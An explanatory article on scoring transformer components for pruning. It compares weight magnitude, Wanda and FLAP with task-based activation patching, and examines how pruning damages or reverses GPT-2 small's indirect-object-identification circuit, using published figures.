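# Scoring neural network components for pruning by their contribution to a task rather than by weight magnitude

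## Pruning, circuits and paired prompts

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network. These parts, called components, can range from a single weight to a whole attention head. Each component gets a pruning score, and those with the lowest scores are removed first. Engineers prune language models to make them cheaper to run, and they most often score components by the size of their weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through the computations of its parts, prune to isolate and study the components that play a role in one behaviour. They therefore need a score that reflects what a component does on a particular task.

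### The removable parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. These vectors, as they pass from layer to layer, form the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update at layer $l$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

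$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Every block only adds to the residual stream, so the final state is a sum of contributions, and we can ask how much each component added.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), reads a vector from each, and writes the weighted sum into the stream at the current token. An MLP neuron works at one position only. One set of weights determines which patterns in the stream activate it, and a second set determines what it writes back. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the experiments on circuits, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

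Structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers, while unstructured pruning removes single weights, leaving a matrix of the same size with zeros scattered through it. To delete a head or neuron, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, set to zero all the weights that feed it and all the weights that carry its output to the residual stream. Sparsity is the fraction removed, so a pruned GPT-2 small that keeps 21 of its 144 heads has a sparsity of 0.85. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) point out in *APP* that models with high unstructured sparsity often need retraining or specialised software.

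Some scores need only the weights, while others also need activations, the values that components produce on real inputs. Collecting activations requires running the model on a small calibration set, for which Andersen and colleagues used 200 samples per task. The choice of inputs matters because a component that serves a rare behaviour is inactive on text that doesn't involve that behaviour, so it appears useless. Filling the calibration set with task prompts activates the task's components, but it also activates those that handle grammar, punctuation and everything else the prompts share with ordinary text.

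### Two aims for one score

Engineers score components to make a smaller model that still works in general, which they check with benchmark accuracy or with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Interpretability researchers score components to find a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one task.

A score that suits an engineer can mislead a researcher by discarding heads that a task needs and keeping heads that it doesn't. A head that matters only when a name occurs twice in a sentence adds little to average performance, so a general score discards it early. The same score keeps a head that is active on all text, even if the task doesn't need it. Zhang and colleagues note that a later layer may cancel a strong signal before it affects the output, so a large activation doesn't show that a head matters either.

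Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a case where the two aims give opposite rankings. They removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights and, in a separate copy of the model, a random 30% of the attention heads. Removing neurons raised perplexity on a set of children's stories from 11.5 to 74.6, while removing heads raised it to 140.1. On a task that requires a choice between two names, however, the model with neurons removed ranked the right name higher in only 17.7% of sentences, far below what guessing would give. The figure was 36.4% with heads removed and 94.8% for the intact model. The experiment used a single random seed, so the results for removing heads could change with another seed, but the 17.7% does not depend on the seed.

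### The IOI task and its paired prompts

The two-name task is indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

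That prompt is the clean one. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alex": "When John and Mary went to the store, Alex bought a drink for". Now no name repeats, and nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. The rest of the sentence is unchanged, so any difference between the model's activations on the two prompts comes from the changed name, and a component that behaves identically on both has not responded to the change.

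The components that a pair of prompts can reveal depend on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe several corruptions of an IOI sentence. Replacing the repeated name with a new one reveals components specific to IOI, such as those that detect the duplicate. Making Mary the giver instead changes the right answer to John but still leaves one name repeated, so a component that only detects repetition may appear to have no effect. Replacing all three names reveals the widest range of components, and they recommend it for finding and confirming every relevant one. Published descriptions can be imprecise about which names change. Andersen and colleagues illustrate their corrupted IOI prompts with the single change from John to Alex, but their command for generating the data replaces all three names.

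To measure success on the task, researchers use the logit difference. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For the example,

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

If the clean prompt yields logits of 16.0 for Mary and 12.5 for John, the logit difference is 3.5, which makes Mary about 33 times as probable as John, since $e^{3.5} \approx 33$. If the corrupted prompt yields 14.1 and 14.2, the difference is −0.1, and the two names are almost equally probable. A component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because a name fits the slot, does not change the difference.

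Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 over more than 100,000 IOI prompts and gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words could follow. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured a logit difference of 2.94 on 300 of their own sentences. Because these baselines differ, it is safer to compare results as percentages of each paper's baseline than as raw values.

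### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "and" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Reach the same result by attending from the second "John" to the token after the first |
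| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the repeat signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

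The S-inhibition heads pass on information about which name is repeated and where that name first appeared. The team fed in altered sentences that reversed or scrambled one of these at a time and found that position has more than twice the effect of the name.

When the team knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because backup heads made up the loss. Scoring each class of heads by the damage from removing it alone would therefore have rated the name movers as nearly worthless. Removing the negative name movers raises the logit difference, so a method that keeps only helpful heads will drop them, although they are plainly part of how the model handles the task.

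Later work uses this circuit as a reference, but a pruning method that keeps a head outside it has not necessarily made a mistake. The team ran the circuit alone, with every other head knocked out, and recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They then tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets and whole classes of heads. However, a search for the worst case found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model has routes to the answer that the 26 heads do not cover. The circuit also leaves out MLPs by design, and knocking out every MLP after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

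### Three ways to remove a component

To ablate a component is to overwrite its output while the model runs. The experimenter has to put something in its place, and the choice affects the result. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the three common options for a component with activation $f(x)$ on input $x$:

- zero ablation, $f(x) \leftarrow 0$
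- mean ablation, $f(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$, the average over a dataset $D$
- replacement by the activation from another input, $f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is usually the corrupted prompt

Setting a head's output to zero is easier to implement than the other replacements but harder to justify. If the output always stays near some non-zero value, later layers may depend on that value as a constant, and removing it then does damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation.

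The other two options remove less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only what varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. The choice of prompts is therefore part of the method. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name occurs twice, because this is true of all of them. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed fixed.

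Mean ablation and replacement can still give different results. The average of many activations may be a vector that the model never produces on a real input, whereas a corrupted activation did occur in a real run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts one average activation, while replacement over many samples averages the effects of many separate insertions. These effects can differ because the network is non-linear.

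### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching puts the third option to work on a pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure the logit difference and compare it with the unpatched clean run.
4. Repeat for the next component.

If patching one head in the earlier example lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.2, that head accounts for 2.3 of the full 3.6 gap between the clean and corrupted prompts, or 64%.

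The copy can also go from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Corrupted-into-clean patching shows whether the model needs a component to keep the behaviour, and clean-into-corrupted patching shows whether the component is enough to restore it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, yet restoring either brings the behaviour back. If the job takes both heads, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Removal alone can therefore easily miss redundancy such as that of the backup name movers.

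Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. It shows that a head matters without showing which later head uses its output. Path patching narrows the change to a single connection, from a sender head to one receiver. The receiver may be the final output or one input of a later head, such as the query, which governs where that head attends. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the procedure runs as follows:

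1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted activation and every other head frozen at its clean one. The MLPs recompute as usual. Freezing the heads blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through a third head.
3. Save the value that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the receiver set to that value, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

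The team worked backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs. With the final output as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops, which identified them as the name movers, and patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused large rises. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. In further rounds, they traced the circuit back to the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.

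Activation patching is slow because it takes a separate forward pass for every component, as Cirillo and colleagues note. Testing each head once takes 144 passes per prompt in GPT-2 small and 1,200 in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads according to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025). The number of connections grows faster, from 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer head and a later-layer head in GPT-2 small to 705,000 in GPT-2-XL. Researchers avoid testing most of these pairs by following only the heads that matter, but each new receiver still requires another sweep over all the heads in earlier layers. At a finer grain, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small.

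Many pruning scores rate every component at once from a few forward passes. Andersen and colleagues use one to discard unpromising heads before path patching. This step helps only if it keeps the heads that the task depends on.

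## Scores built from weight size and activation size

The pruning scores that need the least compute use the size of a component's weights, sometimes combined with the size or variability of the activations those weights receive. They do not test how the component affects the model's output. The three best-known scores of this kind are weight magnitude, Wanda and FLAP, all designed to compress models.

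All three apply to a linear layer, in which a weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y$:

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each coordinate of the input is called a channel, and $W_{ij}$ connects channel $j$ to output $i$. In the matrix that writes an MLP block's result to the residual stream, each channel is one neuron's activation, so deleting a column removes that neuron's output. In the corresponding matrix of an attention block, each head supplies a group of adjacent channels (64 in GPT-2 small), so deleting those columns removes the head's output.

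### Weight magnitude

The magnitude score of a single weight is its absolute value:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

Magnitude pruning needs no calibration set. The idea is older than deep learning, but its modern form comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a network, deleted every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold and retrained what was left. Each layer's threshold was the standard deviation of its weights times a factor, which they set lower for layers that were more sensitive to pruning. This reduced AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy.

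That result depends heavily on retraining. The team could delete about half of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy if they didn't retrain, and eight in every nine if they repeatedly pruned and retrained. Retraining adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, so a score can be wrong about many weights and still lead to a good network. Interpretability researchers can't rely on this, because retraining would change the network they want to explain. The order of removal also matters. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review, cites the finding that a weight deleted early can become important once others are gone.

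Ranking weights by size assumes that all channels carry values of similar size. Weight size partly reflects the training data. When Han and colleagues pruned a network that classifies handwritten digits, most of the weights deleted from the first layer were connected to pixels near the edges of the image, where there is rarely any ink. But a language model's weights reflect everything it trained on, so the magnitude score gives the same ranking for IOI as for any other task.

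To score a whole head or neuron, one takes the norm of all the weights $g$ that belong to it:

$$S_g = \|W_g\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in g} W_{ij}^2}$$

This structured form came later than the work of Han and colleagues, who removed a neuron only after it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights. Zhang and colleagues list norms of this kind among the standard ways to find influential parameters without running the model. The norm has a further weakness for attention heads. A head applies its value weights, which determine what it reads from each token, and then its output weights, so doubling the value weights and halving the output weights changes the norm without changing the head's behaviour.

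### Wanda

Magnitude pruning works badly on large language models that aren't retrained afterwards. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the half of the weights with the smallest magnitudes in each layer of Meta's LLaMA-7B, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 17.29. They attribute this to a few channels whose activations are around 100 times larger than the rest, a known property of language models with about 6 billion parameters or more.

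Suppose that an output has two inputs, with $w_1 = 0.1$, $x_1 = 100$, $w_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$. The first input contributes 10 and the second contributes 1, but the magnitude score removes $w_1$ because it is the smaller weight. Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the norm of its channel:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2, \qquad \|X_j\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t x_{tj}^2}$$

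Here $t$ runs over every token in the calibration set. This makes Wanda an activation-weighted score. Its square has a direct meaning. If we set $W_{ij}$ to zero and change nothing else, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}x_{tj}$ at token $t$, and the squared changes add up to

$$\sum_t (W_{ij}\,x_{tj})^2 = W_{ij}^2\,\|X_j\|_2^2 = S_{ij}^2$$

Wanda ranks weights by how much removing each one would change its layer's output. It assumes that this change is a reasonable guide to the damage later in the network, and it scores each weight as if it were the only one removed.

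The second assumption separates Wanda from SparseGPT, an earlier method that adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones. Its score is

$$S_{ij} = \left[\frac{|W|^2}{\text{diag}\left((X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}\right)}\right]_{ij}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Sun and colleagues show that setting $\lambda$ to zero and discarding the off-diagonal entries of $X^TX$ turns this into the square of Wanda's score. The discarded entries record which channels tend to be active together. SparseGPT needs them to work out which weights can stand in for which, whereas Wanda leaves the survivors as they were. That is an advantage for interpretability, since every remaining weight is one that the original model used.

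Pruning with Wanda goes layer by layer:

1. Run the calibration set, 128 sequences of web text in the original experiments, up to the layer and record the norm of each channel.
2. For each output separately, sort the weights that feed it and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero.
3. Pass the calibration set through the pruned layer to get the inputs of the next one, and repeat.

At 50% sparsity, pruning LLaMA-7B with Wanda gave a perplexity of 7.26, close to SparseGPT's 7.22. Computing the scores took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 54.2%, compared with 46.9% after magnitude pruning and 60.0% for the intact model. At 70% sparsity, Wanda also failed, with a perplexity of 84.5.

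Some of the improvement came from step 2. The magnitude baseline sorted all the weights of a layer together, so Sun and colleagues tried both scores with different groupings. The perplexities for LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity were:

| Weights compared within | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Each output | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Each input channel | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The last row is a tie because weights that read from the same channel share the same norm, so only their own size affects their ranking. Magnitude pruning also gets its best result here, even though it uses no activation data. Under this grouping every channel loses half its weights, so no very large channel can lose nearly all of its weights. Much of magnitude pruning's apparent weakness at ranking weights probably came from how the cuts were divided among channels.

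Wanda is not sensitive to the amount of calibration text. With a single sequence, it reached a perplexity of 7.66, nearly as good as with 128 sequences. The channel norms that matter must therefore be fairly stable from one text to another. This stability is convenient for compression, but it suggests that the norms may not change much with the task either.

### FLAP

Wanda removes the same share of the weights into every output, so it doesn't produce a ranking of heads or neurons. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, first built a structured version, Wanda-sp, by adding up the scores in each column:

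$$S_j = \sum_i |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

They then proposed a different score, FLAP. It starts from their observation that many channels in LLaMA models barely change from one sample to the next. A channel of this kind adds almost the same vector to the output every time, however large its values are, so a constant can replace it. FLAP therefore scores a channel by how far it fluctuates around its mean:

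$$S_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(X_{n,j,:} - \bar{X}_j\right)^2 \cdot \|W_{:,j}\|_2^2$$

$N$ is the number of calibration samples, 1,024 by default. $X_{n,j,:}$ contains the values of channel $j$ at the token positions of sample $n$, and $\bar{X}_j$ is the channel's mean over all samples and positions. The last factor is the squared norm of the column of weights that multiplies the channel.

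These raw scores differ widely between layers, and between attention and MLP blocks. A single cut-off would empty some blocks and leave others untouched. An and colleagues therefore standardise the scores within each block of each layer, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{S}_j = \frac{S_j - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{sd}(S)}$$

To score each head, they combine its channels' standardised scores and correct for size, because deleting a head from LLaMA-7B removes about 170 times as many weights as deleting a neuron. They then apply one cut-off to the whole model, so some layers can lose more than others.

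After standardising, a high score means that a head fluctuates more than the other heads in its layer, so a layer's average score doesn't reflect how many of a circuit's heads it contains. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains six of the 26 IOI heads and layer 1 contains none, but the standardised scores average zero in both.

The last part of FLAP is a bias term. Let $M$ be a mask with 1 for each channel kept and 0 for each channel removed. The pruned layer computes

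$$Wx \approx (M \odot W)\,x + B_0, \qquad B_0 = W\left((1-M)\odot\bar{X}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $B_0$ is a fixed vector that puts back the average contribution of everything removed.

### A constant channel and a varying channel

A small example shows how far the scores can disagree. Take two channels, each with a single outgoing weight of 1, and four readings from each:

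| | Readings | Magnitude | Wanda | FLAP (unstandardised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Channel B | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.33 |

A and B have the same magnitude score. Wanda uses the activation norm, which is $\sqrt{4 \times 10^2} = 20$ for A and $\sqrt{0 + 4 + 0 + 4} \approx 2.83$ for B. FLAP uses the sample variance. A is always 10, so its variance is 0. B is always 1 away from its mean of 1, so its variance is $4/3 \approx 1.33$. If one channel must be pruned, Wanda keeps A and FLAP keeps B.

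Each choice is right for its own way of removing things. Wanda puts zero in place of the lost channel. Zeroing A lowers the output by 10 at every reading, a total squared error of 400, while zeroing B costs only 8. FLAP puts the mean in place of the lost channel. Replacing A with a constant 10 costs nothing, while replacing B with a constant 1 leaves a total squared error of 4. The two kinds of error are linked by

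$$\sum_t x_t^2 = N\bar{x}^2 + \sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2$$

with $N$ readings in all. Wanda's score depends on the whole left-hand side, and FLAP's only on the last term. For A, the mean accounts for all of the 400. For B, it accounts for half of the 8.

### The bias term as mean ablation

In the intact model, channel $j$ adds $W_{:,j}\,x_j$ to the output. Under mean ablation, it adds $W_{:,j}\bar{X}_j$ instead. That vector is the same for every token, so FLAP deletes the column of weights and stores the vector as a bias. Removing a head this way is therefore equivalent to mean-ablating it, with the average taken over the calibration set.

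Replacing $x_j$ with its mean leaves an error of $W_{:,j}(x_j - \bar{X}_j)$. The average squared size of this error is the channel's variance times $\|W_{:,j}\|_2^2$, which is FLAP's score before standardisation, apart from a constant factor. The score therefore estimates the local error from mean-ablating one channel, much as Wanda's score estimates the local error from zeroing one weight. The estimate is rougher for a head, because its channels vary together and their errors can reinforce or cancel each other.

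FLAP's average is also cruder than the per-template averages Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, because FLAP uses one mean for all positions.

An and colleagues' own tests suggest that the replacement and the division of cuts between layers matter more than the choice of score. In LLaMA-7B with half the parameters removed, Wanda-sp gave a perplexity of 366 and FLAP gave 31.8. (Their intact model scored 12.6, not the 5.68 of Sun and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.) But Wanda-sp had neither the bias term nor the global cut-off. When every score had the bias term, the gap almost closed:

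| Score | Same share removed from every layer | Global cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Norm with weight size, as in Wanda-sp | 84.79 | 34.09 |
| Variance alone | 55.41 | 33.33 |
| Variance with weight size, as in FLAP | 57.57 | 31.80 |

Adding the global cut-off to the norm-based score lowered perplexity by 50.7 points. Replacing that score with the full FLAP score, which combines variance and weight size, lowered it by a further 2.3. Variance alone did nearly as well as the full score.

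Andersen and colleagues used FLAP to look for circuits and left out its bias term because they wanted only the ranking of heads. FLAP can rank a head with a large constant output at the bottom, and zeroing such a head without the bias term to compensate could do real harm. Their circuit test mostly avoids this problem because it gives each head outside the circuit its corrupted activation rather than zero.

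### Task prompts as the calibration set

Recent work still refers to all three scores. Magnitude pruning remains a baseline. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used it on GPT-2 in 2026, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes it as common but poor on large models. *Thanos* (2025) proposes a newer pruning algorithm and describes Wanda's procedure for comparison. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, presents Wanda's formula as a reference method. FLAP is the baseline closest to circuit research. Andersen and colleagues chose it in 2025 because it scores whole heads and needs no retraining.

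Wanda and FLAP depend on a calibration set, so an obvious way to adapt them to a task is to calibrate them on its prompts. The choice of text has some effect. When An and colleagues calibrated FLAP on Wikipedia instead of general web text, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 43.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and rose from 60.2% to 61.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Andersen and colleagues went further and ran FLAP on the clean prompts of each task.

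FLAP's fluctuation score still doesn't isolate the task. Wanda keeps a channel whose activation is 10 on all text, because it is also 10 on IOI prompts. FLAP discards that channel, but the names, places and objects also change between IOI prompts, and the words change between positions. A head that copies information from the previous token will fluctuate on any text. Every clean prompt contains the repeated name that defines the task, so a channel that responds to the repetition in the same way each time doesn't vary between prompts at that position. It fluctuates only because it is inactive at other positions, and the same is true of a channel that responds to commas.

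The results of Andersen and colleagues support this. Even at fairly low sparsity, FLAP often removed heads that the tasks depend on, including induction heads. When GPT-2 small had to complete a name from earlier in the text, FLAP removed the first head of their reference circuit at a sparsity of only 0.13. They conclude that a head with a high score is not necessarily critical to the task. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend using scores based on activation size only as a first screen, before tests that intervene on the model.

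More clean prompts would not solve the problem. Suppose one channel is active at the second "John" because the name has occurred before, and another is active there because the word is a name that begins a clause. If their activations on clean prompts are identical and their weights are the same size, Wanda and FLAP must give them identical scores. Changing the second "John" to "Alex" would switch off the first channel but not the second, and the contrastive version of FLAP uses that difference.

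## What magnitude-based pruning does to a known circuit

A magnitude score uses no information about the task, but it could still spare a circuit if the heads that matter tend to have large weights. We can check this on the IOI circuit because Wang and colleagues identified its 26 heads. Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned GPT-2 small in twelve ways and examined what happened to those heads. Magnitude pruning broke the behaviour differently depending on whether they removed heads or neurons.

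### Twelve pruned models

The twelve models combine two kinds of component (attention heads or MLP neurons), two ways of choosing them (by magnitude or at random) and three levels of sparsity (30%, 50% and 70%). The pair did no retraining after the cuts. They scored head $h$ and neuron $n$ by

$$S_h = \|W_Q^h\|_2, \qquad S_n = \|W_{\text{in}}^n\|_2$$

where $W_Q^h$ contains the head's query weights and $W_{\text{in}}^n$ contains the weights that feed the neuron. They ranked all the heads, or all the neurons, across the whole model and removed those with the lowest scores. For the random versions, they removed the same fraction from every layer.

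The intact model had a mean logit difference of 2.942 and an accuracy of 94.8%, where accuracy is the share of sentences in which the right name gets the higher logit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say they tested 300 sentences, but that can't produce a score of 94.8%, because 284 right answers would give 94.7% and 285 would give 95.0%. Their companion study, *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), reports the same logit difference and accuracy from 1,000 prompts, which is probably the true sample size here too.

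| Sparsity | Removed | Logit difference | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 2.942 | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| 30% | Heads, by magnitude | 0.200 | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 30% | Heads, at random | −0.706 | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| 30% | Neurons, by magnitude | −2.475 | 17.7% | 74.6 |
| 30% | Neurons, at random | −0.896 | 35.6% | 102.1 |
| 50% | Heads, by magnitude | −0.199 | 45.7% | 41.2 |
| 50% | Heads, at random | −0.593 | 31.0% | 140.7 |
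| 50% | Neurons, by magnitude | −1.318 | 33.7% | 262.3 |
| 50% | Neurons, at random | −0.502 | 38.2% | 300.5 |
| 70% | Heads, by magnitude | −0.113 | 47.9% | 83.8 |
| 70% | Heads, at random | −0.242 | 41.6% | 538.4 |
| 70% | Neurons, by magnitude | −0.692 | 42.2% | 18,934 |
| 70% | Neurons, at random | −0.038 | 47.9% | 1,126 |

None of the pruned models can still do the task. Even the best one lost 93% of the logit difference.

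To find out why, the pair used direct logit attribution, which splits the logit difference into what each component's own output adds. In the intact model, the name movers add 3.58, the backup name movers 0.43 and the S-inhibition heads 0.38, while the negative name movers subtract 2.09. The previous token, duplicate token and induction heads add almost nothing directly, because they work through later heads.

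### Heads pruned by magnitude: the circuit disappears

At 30% sparsity, magnitude head pruning removed 10 of the circuit's 26 heads, not far above the average of about eight expected from removing 43 of the 144 heads at random. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the heads with low scores were disproportionately the late ones that write the answer. The removed heads included both negative name movers and the name mover 10.0. Head 9.9 remained and still attended far more to "Mary" (0.54) than to "John" (0.08). But the name movers as a class kept only 9% of their original contribution, so attending to the right name no longer raised its logit much.

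At 50% sparsity, the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers contributed nothing, because none remained. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say the same of the S-inhibition heads, but in their figures those heads are at −7% of their original contribution at 50% sparsity and reach zero only at 70%.

This kind of damage is easy to detect because a head whose query and key weights are all zero attends equally to every token. The removed heads gave 0.067 of their attention to "Mary" and 0.133 to "John", which matches equal attention over 15 tokens when "John" occurs twice.

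With its output heads gone, the model performs close to chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the rest of the network still happens to favour the right name in most sentences. But their accuracies of 45.7% and 47.9% at the two higher sparsities mean that it favours the wrong name slightly more often.

### Neurons pruned by magnitude: the circuit reverses

Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads and their weights intact, but the model then preferred the wrong name in more than 80% of sentences. The contributions of the main head classes show what changed. The S-inhibition and negative name mover results, originally reported as percentages, are converted here into logits.

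| Class | Intact model | 30% of neurons removed by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.58 | −1.10 |
| Backup name movers | +0.43 | −0.51 |
| S-inhibition | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| Negative name movers | −2.09 | +0.48 |
| Total | +2.29 | −1.05 |

The name movers still copied the name they attended to, but they now attended mainly to the wrong one. Head 9.6 gave 0.65 of its attention to "John" and 0.05 to "Mary", and head 9.9 gave 0.60 and 0.12. The same shift would explain why the negative name movers' contribution changed from negative to positive. These heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, so they favor "Mary" if they attend to "John". A positive contribution raises the logit difference, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka count the change of sign as further harm.

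The four classes together account for −1.05 of the −2.475 logit difference. The reversal of the circuit's output heads therefore explains less than half of the error. The rest of the preference for "John" came from other components, such as the remaining neurons or heads outside the circuit.

Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 42.2% as the share of neurons removed by magnitude increased from 30% to 70%, even though the model had almost lost the ability to predict ordinary text. Faumi and Sumanathilaka explain that after moderate damage the heads can still distinguish the two names but point to the wrong one, while after severe damage they can't distinguish the names at all.

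Removing heads at random also produced negative logit differences, which the pair attribute to the loss of early heads. Random pruning removes some of the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads and leaves some name movers running on faulty input. Their path patching results fit this account. At 30% sparsity, magnitude head pruning most damaged the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which lost 87% of its effect. Three connections between earlier stages lost 37% to 67%. After random head pruning, those three connections had lost more than 100%, meaning their effect had changed sign.

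### An unsettled explanation

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to "context poisoning". They say magnitude pruning removes the largest MLP neurons, which encode the names and positions that attention heads rely on. But they also describe their method as removing the neurons with the smallest scores, so one of the two statements must be wrong. If they removed the largest neurons, the experiment did not test magnitude pruning in the usual sense. If they removed the smallest, their explanation fails, and neurons with small weights must matter more to this task than their size suggests.

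The perplexities are weak evidence for the second reading. At 30% and 50% sparsity, pruning neurons by magnitude raised perplexity on ordinary text less than pruning them at random, as one would expect if the neurons chosen by magnitude were the small ones. But at 70%, it raised perplexity far more.

Other work supports the idea that bad input can make intact name movers favor the wrong name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, so that both the repeated name and its position were wrong. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, even though they removed no heads.

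It is less clear where the bad input comes from in the pruned model, but the first MLP is one candidate. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out this layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any other single MLP has little effect. Ranking neurons across the whole model can remove many more from one layer than from another, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't report how many each layer lost. They did find severe damage near the input. At layer 1, the relative error of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from learned features, rose from 0.44 in the intact model to 156. However, random neuron pruning at 30% left this error at 0.69 and still produced a negative logit difference, so this kind of early damage can't explain every case.

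A simpler possibility is that a damaged model favours the name that occurs more often. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest this, without testing it, for DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2. DistilGPT-2 has no counterpart to layers 9 to 11, where GPT-2's name movers are, yet its logit difference is −0.467 and its accuracy is 35.2%. A model can therefore prefer the wrong name without having any name movers to reverse. The same tendency might explain the part of the −2.475 that does not come from the circuit, but it would not fully explain head 9.6. If that head attended equally to every mention of a name, "John" would get twice as much attention as "Mary", but it got about thirteen times as much.

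### Perplexity and circuit damage

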